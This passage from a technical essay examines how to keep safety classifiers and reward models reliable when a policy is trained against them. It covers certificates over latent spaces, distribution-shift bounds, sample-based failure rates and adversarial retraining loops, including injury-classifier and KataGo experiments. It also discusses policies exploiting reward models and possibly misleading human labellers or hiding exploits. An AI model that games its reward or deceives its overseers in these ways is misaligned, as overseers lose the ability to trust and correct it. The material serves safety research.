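The taxiing and braking studies used a fixed generator to stand in for the outside world, but in the running example, the developer trains the generator against the safety classifier. Every update changes the picture that a given set of latents produces, so a proof about a cell of latents no longer applies after the update.

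The proof in the grey braking example took 1,043 GPU-hours. At that rate, running a proof after each of 300 training steps would take about 36 years on one graphics card. A developer could verify only the final policy, but then they could not use the proof to guide training, and it would no longer apply after any later fine-tuning.

A developer could avoid this by freezing the generator and training a separate policy that only chooses its latents. Every picture such a policy could produce would lie in the frozen generator's range. One cover of the permitted latents would then apply to all policies, however long they trained, provided the system forced the latents to stay within the permitted set. The drawback is limited variety, since four latents are enough to describe a runway seen from different positions but not most of what users ask an image generator to draw.

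Even with four latents, a cover for "not violent" would be much harder to label than the taxiing cover. Katz and colleagues' flight simulator recorded the aircraft's position with each picture, and "on the runway" means at most 10 metres from the centre line. No simulator records whether a picture is violent. With five people judging each cell, as in Song and colleagues' test, labelling 160,000 cells would take about 1,100 hours.

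The label may also differ between the centre of a cell and its edges. People could judge the corners as well, which would add 194,481 pictures to the four-latent grid. Agreement between the corners would be evidence that the label is constant across the cell, but not proof, because a knife could appear and disappear in between. With 20 latents, each cell would have about a million corners.

Some cells will contain both violent and harmless pictures. Suppose increasing one latent gradually turns a handshake into a punch, whatever the values of the other three. The boundary between safe and unsafe then runs through a layer of 8,000 cells, or 5% of the total. The developer must divide these cells further or have the classifier reject every picture in them. Smaller cells will not resolve any disagreement among labellers about where the punch begins.

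### Paths through a latent space

Verifying a few chosen paths through the latents takes much less computation than verifying all of them. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, found the latents for a photograph of a face and for its mirror image, then considered every point on the straight line between them. Along this line, the generator's images show the head gradually turning from one side to the other. They wanted to prove that the output of a second network, which detects 40 attributes such as baldness, stays the same throughout the turn.

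Ordinary bound propagation fails here because it usually encloses the pictures in a convex region, which contains the straight line in pixel space between any two of its points. The region therefore includes the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end pictures, a double exposure that the generator never produces on this path. Mirman and colleagues' method follows the path itself. Each ReLU layer bends the line at certain points, so the method tracks a growing chain of straight segments. When the chain becomes too long, the method encloses groups of short segments in boxes, which saves memory but loses some precision.

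For the turning head, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole path, for each of four generators. On a second path, which added a moustache to a face, 30 attributes provably stayed the same. The method can also bound the fraction of a path on which an answer holds. For the attribute "no beard", that fraction was between 83.522% and 83.528%.

The "no beard" result could be a fault in the detector or a reasonable response to new facial hair. The proof shows what the detector outputs along the path, but a person still has to decide what it should output. For example, if a path through a safety classifier's inputs gradually added a weapon, the classifier's output should change.

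These generators had 32 or 64 latents, and a path covers only one dimension of that space. A grid with 20 positions for each of 32 latents contains about 2 × 10⁴⁰ lines in any one direction, and verifying all of them would still leave the gaps between them unchecked. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* adds that certifying a meaningful change requires a direction in latent space that makes only that change, which generative models rarely provide without extra work.

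A developer can also define the path by a known transformation, without a generator. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, adapts randomized smoothing to transformations such as blurring or brightening a picture by adding noise to the amount of blur or brightness instead of to the pixels. Rotation needs a different method because it requires interpolating pixel values. Weber samples many angles, bounds how much the picture can differ between neighbouring angles, and uses pixel noise to certify the classifier's verdict over that difference. A rotation moves a picture a long way in pixel distance, but the certificate needs to cover only one number, the angle. The certificate covers a larger region around a particular photograph, but it still needs that photograph as an anchor.

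Even one-dimensional proofs can cover very little. One test in the 2026 competition checks whether a classifier's verdict stays the same when the camera moves up to around a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one metre of movement in a straight line would take about 50,000 such proofs. Current tools may be able to handle a larger radius, but the test's proposers considered this one worth setting as a problem.

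### Boxes around sentences

Another test in the competition, safeNLP, applies the same idea to text, and its task is close to a safety classifier's. Its proposers took sentences from two collections, one about chatbots disclosing that they are not human and one about harmful medical advice. They changed characters and words in each sentence and had a language model rephrase it, while trying to keep the meaning. An embedding network then turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and for each sentence they drew the smallest box containing all its versions.

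In the 2026 competition, a tool had 20 seconds for each of 1,080 boxes to prove that a small classifier gives the same verdict everywhere in the box. Such a box can include paraphrases that replace nearly every word, and no edit-based certificate could cover those. The proposers suggest that networks verified this way could filter inputs to larger language systems.

A box's reliability depends on the sentences used to define it. Nobody verified the embedding network, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. Training could lead a policy to such sentences, which is a risk for any certificate on learned features. The boxes also leave most of the space uncovered. If each box spanned a tenth of the range in all 30 dimensions, 1,080 of them would fill about one part in 10²⁷ of the space.

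### Guarantees for a shifted distribution

A developer who cannot cover every output might settle for a limit on the average error, which distribution-shift certificates provide. They start from a distribution on which people have measured the classifier's error, and bound the error on every other distribution within a stated distance of it. The error is measured against true labels, so the bound covers false acceptances directly. Because the bound holds even for the worst of these distributions, a policy that stays within that distance cannot exceed the bound by concentrating its outputs on the classifier's mistakes, as it can with verified robust accuracy.

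Whether these certificates help depends on how large a shift they allow. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the outputs of one must be moved to obtain the other. In the running example, a certificate that allows a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 permits moving every picture by 0.5, or moving 9% of the pictures by 5.5 and leaving the rest alone. If moving a picture by 5.5 can add a knife that the classifier misses, the certificate cannot guarantee a false-acceptance rate below 9%.

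A trained generator may shift much farther than 0.5. If all its pictures are at least 5.5 away from every picture in the reference distribution, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at least 5.5, and a certificate for 0.5 does not apply.

Weber's certificates need only the classifier's outputs, not its internal structure, so they work for large networks such as the language model BERT. They use the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each output and ignores how similar the outputs look. For distributions *P* and *Q*, the squared distance is

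*H*² = 1 − Σ √(*P*(*x*) · *Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all outputs *x*. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no output in common.

Suppose one in a million reference outputs is a false acceptance. Among all distributions within Hellinger distance *H*, the largest possible rate *p* satisfies

√(*p* · 10⁻⁶) + √((1 − *p*) · (1 − 10⁻⁶)) = 1 − *H*².

*p* is about 0.023% at a distance of 0.01, 2% at 0.1, and 44% at 0.5. A certificate could therefore give useful assurance after a very slight change in the policy, but not after the larger changes that training against a reward is usually meant to produce.

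Weber reports that, in tests on images and text, the bounds accurately captured the worst-case change in performance. That supports using them for the shifts they were built for, such as a change in how often each category appears. But a generator that learns to draw new kinds of picture may produce outputs that have almost no probability under the reference distribution. If it produced only such pictures, the Hellinger distance would be close to 1, and the certificate would allow any error rate.

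Before using either kind of certificate, the developer must also show that the policy is within the allowed distance. For language models that output the probability of each text, the developer can estimate the sum in the Hellinger formula by sampling texts *x* from the trained policy *Q* and averaging √(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), where *P* is the reference. Many image generators do not provide such probabilities, and estimating a Wasserstein distance between sets of pictures in 3,072 dimensions would take an impractical number of samples.

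### Failure rates measured on samples

The simplest guarantee comes from labelling a random sample of outputs. In the earlier test of a best-of-1,000 filter, 3,000 outputs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This method works in any number of dimensions and needs no certificate, distance measure or assumption about how labels vary. It also allows for some failures, which a full cover does not.

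The number of samples needed rises quickly with the precision required. Mirman and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, using an exact binomial interval with 99.99% confidence and sampling until the interval was narrower than 0.002. When the true rate is near one half, that takes about 3.8 million samples. Sampling frequently exceeded their limit of 60 seconds, while their own method produced guaranteed bounds of that width in under 30 seconds on average. A network judged every picture in their experiments, but human judges spending five seconds on each of 3.8 million samples would need more than 5,000 hours.

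A measured rate describes the policy that produced the samples. When training changes the policy, outputs that were too rare to appear in the sample can become common, and the old labels contain no information about them. If the policy produced a certain violent picture once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of 3,000 would miss it 97% of the time. An update that made the picture a thousand times as likely would raise its rate to 1%, ten times the limit the developer had just established.

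The developer can use a rate measured before an update to limit the rate afterwards by bounding how much the policy changed. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If this distance is at most 1%, a rate below 0.1% before the update is below 1.1% afterwards. Each further update of this size raises the limit by another percentage point, so it is 10.1% after ten updates and above 100% after 100, when it no longer rules anything out.

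Reweighting the old labelled sample can give an estimate for the new policy if the developer knows how much more or less likely each output has become. The estimate is unreliable when training favours outputs that the old policy almost never produced, because the sample contains few or none of them.

The remaining option is to label fresh outputs from every version of the policy. For a run of 300 updates, the developer would want 95% confidence that all 300 limits hold at once, so each limit can have an error probability of at most 1 in 6,000. To show a failure rate below 0.1% at that level, people would have to label about 8,700 outputs per update without finding a failure. The whole run would take 2.6 million labels, or about 3,600 hours at five seconds each.

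If the developer freezes the policy first, 3,000 labels are enough. The developer must choose the version before seeing its results, since testing many versions and keeping one that happens to pass makes a false assurance more likely. The sample should use prompts from real users. The guarantee lasts until someone retrains the policy, users' requests change, or the system starts selecting among its outputs by score.

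## Testing with an optimizer and retraining on what it finds

A developer who cannot cover the reachable output set can still search it for false acceptances. The developer trains a policy to find them, has people label the policy's outputs, retrains the classifier on the classifier's mistakes, and repeats. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs chosen because it gets them wrong. The process can remove many false acceptances, but even when a search finds none, a stronger search might.

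### One round of the loop

In the running example, a round has five steps.

1. The developer freezes the classifier and trains a test generator against it, using at least as much compute as the real generator will get.
2. People label a random sample of the test generator's accepted pictures, plus the highest-scoring ones.
3. The developer adds these pictures to the labelled set. The false acceptances are candidates for new violent anchors.
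4. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged set and computes every certificate again.
5. The developer trains a new test generator against the retrained classifier.

If the developer rewards the test generator only for acceptance, the generator may produce only grey squares and reveal no classifier errors, so its task should include prompts that ask for fight scenes. The harmless pictures from step 2 are also useful for retraining, because without them the classifier might learn to reject everything in the same style as the violent ones.

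Step 4 is necessary because a certificate is a proof about one particular network, and retraining changes the network. None of the 10,000 old certificates applies to the new classifier, which may also misclassify some of the old anchors.

The new certificates rule out very few of the classifier's errors by themselves. Suppose the test generator finds a violent picture that the classifier accepts, and the retrained classifier rejects it with a certified radius of 0.5. A copy with every value raised by three brightness steps is about 0.65 away, so the certificate does not cover it. The retrained classifier will probably reject the copy too, but only because it has generalized from the example. The success of testing and retraining therefore depends on how well the classifier generalizes, which a certificate around the new example does not measure.

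### When to stop

A reasonable rule is to fix a search budget in advance and stop testing and retraining when ten new test generators, trained from different starting points, have each used up that budget without a failure. To check for failures, people label 3,000 randomly chosen accepted pictures from each generator, which takes about 42 hours in total at five seconds per picture. If none of a generator's 3,000 pictures is violent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all its accepted pictures are violent. This confidence level applies to each generator separately.

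The result is much weaker evidence about the next generator. If the ten searches are independent runs of the same procedure, an eleventh could have up to a 26% chance of finding a failure, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 searches in a row that find none.

Even 59 failures would set no limit on how often a different kind of search, such as one with more compute or a better reward, could succeed. For example, Bukharin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded where attacks limited to small changes had mostly failed.

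Two precautions make a failed search more informative. The developer can first run the same search against the original classifier, whose failures are already known. A search that finds nothing there is too weak to be a useful test. The developer should also exclude at least one kind of search from retraining and use it only for the final test, because a classifier may learn to resist the searches it was retrained on without resisting others.

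### An injury classifier attacked by people

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, ran a version of this loop in which people did most of the searching. Their classifier took a three-sentence story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and predicted whether the new sentence described a character being injured. A filter discarded each sentence the classifier flagged, and the generator produced another.

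The first classifier was trained on about 166,000 labelled examples based on fan fiction. Three rounds of attack followed. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, then a language model paraphrased these, and finally contractors used a tool that suggested word changes. Ziegler and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the same number of examples, so any improvement came from the kind of example rather than the number.

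| Measurement | Before the three rounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test set, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after the three rounds of retraining, although performance on the ordinary test set did not improve. A developer who relied on that test set could not have told the original and retrained classifiers apart.

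The search tool offset most of the gain from retraining. A contractor without the tool needed 20 minutes to beat the original classifier, and a contractor with it needed 26 minutes to beat the final one.

The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated ten failures from each classifier without knowing which classifier each came from. The worst one for the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But the failures were mild partly because of how the contractors had searched for them. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they used different strategies and found more serious failures involving direct injury.

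Retraining showed little sign of creating new weaknesses, since most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to a very strict threshold: the filter accepted a sentence only if the classifier's injury score was below about 0.2%. Rejecting a quarter of the harmless sentences was acceptable because the generator could try again, and human raters found the filtered sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

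The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker. Their results therefore do not show how well the classifier would have withstood a policy optimized against it, since a contractor's extra 24 minutes cannot be converted into an amount of training compute.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

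Tseng, McLean and colleagues ran the loop of testing and retraining with trained attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Go suits this experiment because its rules determine the winner, so nobody has to label the results. The team began with the adversary described earlier, which Wang and colleagues had trained in 2022 to beat the Go program KataGo. It wins by capturing a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Amateur players can easily learn to defend against this.

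Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had started a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network.

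The table shows how often new adversaries then won. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches ahead before each move. The December 2023 version already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Different attack, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
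| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained outside the loop | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained outside the loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The successful attacks took much less compute to train than the programs they beat. The attack with no ring took 6% as much as the program it beat. After the nine rounds, the last adversary in the loop had taken 26% as much as the defended program, and the one trained outside the loop had taken less than 5%.

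In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time when it used 256 visits. But it did not learn a general defense. All the adversaries in the loop attacked ring-shaped groups, and each new variation worked, even though the differences in size and position matter little to a human player. A safety classifier retrained on violent pictures might similarly learn to reject those pictures and close variants without learning what makes them violent.

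The experiment also shows that failing to find a strong attack can be misleading. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did fairly poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, but the last adversary could beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries got stuck during training. A developer who saw only the weaker adversaries' results might have thought the loop was nearly finished. Similarly, the adversary trained outside the loop won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, while the last adversary in the loop won 42% against the same program at 65,536 visits.

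The nine rounds made the program somewhat harder to beat at high visit counts. The original had lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. The main obstacle was that finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

The comparison is indirect because KataGo plays Go rather than classifying inputs, and it had no certificates. In some respects, a Go program should be easier to defend than a safety classifier. KataGo's average play is far better than any human's, an opponent has few legal moves, and making the program more robust need not weaken its ordinary play. But a safety classifier can reject anything unfamiliar, while a Go program has to choose a move. The results also date from 2024 and do not show how well a current system would resist attacks.

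Bukharin and colleagues (2025) later applied adversarial training to reward models, using the replies that their attacking policy found as additional training data. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reported slower policy drift for adversarially trained reward models, but a developer cannot infer from this how much compute a new attacker would need.

### Whether fresh labels can keep pace

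Chatbot developers often run a form of this loop already. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a policy's outputs, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. If people keep labelling new outputs during training, they will see many of the exploits the policy finds. Researchers disagree about whether this continued labelling makes a fragile reward model safe to use.

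On the optimistic view, a reward model only has to be accurate on the outputs that the policy will produce before the next labels arrive. If the policy finds an exploit, people mark it down in the next batch, the retrained reward model gives it a lower score, and the policy stops producing it. A fragile reward model therefore requires extra labels but does not make the final policy unsafe. A KL penalty also helps by slowing the policy's change between batches. Optimists add that larger models have tended to need fewer labels, and that companies have a commercial reason to fix reward models that policies exploit.

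A sceptic can accept much of this argument. In the simplest case, where people can judge every output correctly, the worst outcome is probably a useless policy that keeps moving from one exploit to the next. The remaining dispute is over how many labels it would take to avoid that outcome. The number may be manageable if one correction removes a whole class of exploits, but it could grow exponentially if nearly every exploit needs its own, and then the developer might as well have people judge every output directly. KataGo kept losing to variants of one attack despite deliberate and extensive adversarial training, which is evidence for the sceptic's view.

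*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says that human corrections can reduce reward hacking, but that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. The policy may also learn to mislead the people giving the corrections, in which case more labels would not help. Corrections could fall furthest behind when training teaches a new ability, because that takes many more updates than bringing out one the model already has.

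An exploit can spread through a policy's outputs before labelling catches it. Suppose an exploit starts at one in 10,000 outputs and its share doubles every two training steps, while people label 200 outputs every ten steps. At step 10, the exploit makes up 0.32% of outputs, and the sample has only a 47% chance of including it. By step 20, it makes up about 10%, and the sample will almost certainly include it. Labelling 2,000 outputs at step 10 would have raised the chance of catching it then to more than 99%.

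During training, this delay may do little harm because nobody outside the company sees the outputs. A more cautious developer can return the policy to its last checkpoint whenever people find an exploit, then repeat the training with the corrected reward model. Training continues from there only when people approve of the policy's outputs. This takes more compute and labels than ordinary training, but it avoids building on a known exploit.

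Without such a precaution, the policy is rewarded for exploits for some time, and there are only conjectures about the lasting effects. Sceptics worry that later training might teach the policy to hide this behaviour instead of removing it, while optimists expect a brief period of such rewards to have little lasting effect.

The optimistic argument is persuasive as long as people keep labelling and the aim is good average behaviour. It does not justify freezing the classifier and continuing to optimize against it, for example by using it to choose the best of 1,000 pictures for each user. The selected pictures may differ from anything people labelled during training. The argument also doesn't help much when a single failure would be unacceptable, since a rare exploit can go unnoticed in every batch.

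### Training a reward model against the policy that will exploit it

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes the loop as a game between two players. It mainly concerns learned simulators, which developers use to train policies for robots and other controlled systems. A policy can exploit a simulator's errors much as it can exploit a reward model's, and the paper extends its approach to reward models by analogy.

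Let *R* be the true reward, *R̂* the learned reward, and *V*(π, *R*) the average reward that policy π would earn under *R*. The reward model should achieve

min over *R̂* of max over π of |*V*(π, *R*) − *V*(π, *R̂*)|.

The policy player looks for the policy whose learned reward is furthest from its true reward. The model player chooses the reward model that minimizes this maximum gap, which is why the problem is called minimax.

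For example, suppose one reward model is exactly right about every picture except a rare one, which it scores 1 too high, and another is wrong by 0.05 about every picture. The first probably has the lower average error on test pictures. But if a policy can produce any picture, the largest error is 1 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, so the second is better by the minimax rule.

For a practical procedure, Dann and colleagues propose training a reward model on all the human labels so far, training a policy to maximize its score, showing the policy's outputs to people, adding their corrections, and repeating. The formula instead uses a policy that maximizes the reward model's error. If the highest-scoring outputs are good, the practical procedure may never reveal that the reward model overrates others with slightly lower scores. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker is closer to the formula,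 because it was rewarded for outputs that a second reward model scored low.

The theory's main guarantee depends on how well the labelled data cover the outputs policies can produce. If no policy under consideration makes any output more than κ times as likely as it is in the data, the largest gap is at most κ times the average error on the data. For best-of-1,000 sampling from the distribution that supplied the data, κ is at most 1,000, so an average error of 0.00001 limits the gap to 0.01. If the policy can concentrate on any single image, the guarantee is as useless as the earlier bound based on expected error. Dann and colleagues call κ the critical bottleneck and note that the guarantee is void if the data miss the outputs an adversary will reach.

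They address this problem by collecting new data wherever the model's error seems largest. They prove that this process approaches an equilibrium if both players use "no-regret" methods, meaning that each player's average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The result applies to the average of the models from all rounds, not to the last one. It also requires convexity, which neural network training lacks, as Dann and colleagues acknowledge when discussing learning rates. Even at the equilibrium, the error may be large if no available model matches human judgement everywhere.

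The guarantees for simulators also assume that a policy's expected future reward changes gradually with its situation. The active method assumes that the developer can collect real data wherever the adversary directs. For a safety classifier, the developer would need correct human labels for any picture the policy produces.

Dann and colleagues tested the method only on simulators for control tasks. In five tasks, it reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in regions where motion changes abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. For a simulated pendulum, error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. A safety classifier trained this way might likewise become less accurate on ordinary pictures.

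In a further test, policies trained entirely inside the new simulators performed almost optimally in the real versions of all four tasks, while policies trained in ordinary simulators failed in three. Each method used a million steps of real experience to build its simulator. If each step were a picture that a person had to label, at five seconds per picture, the labeling would take about 1,400 hours.
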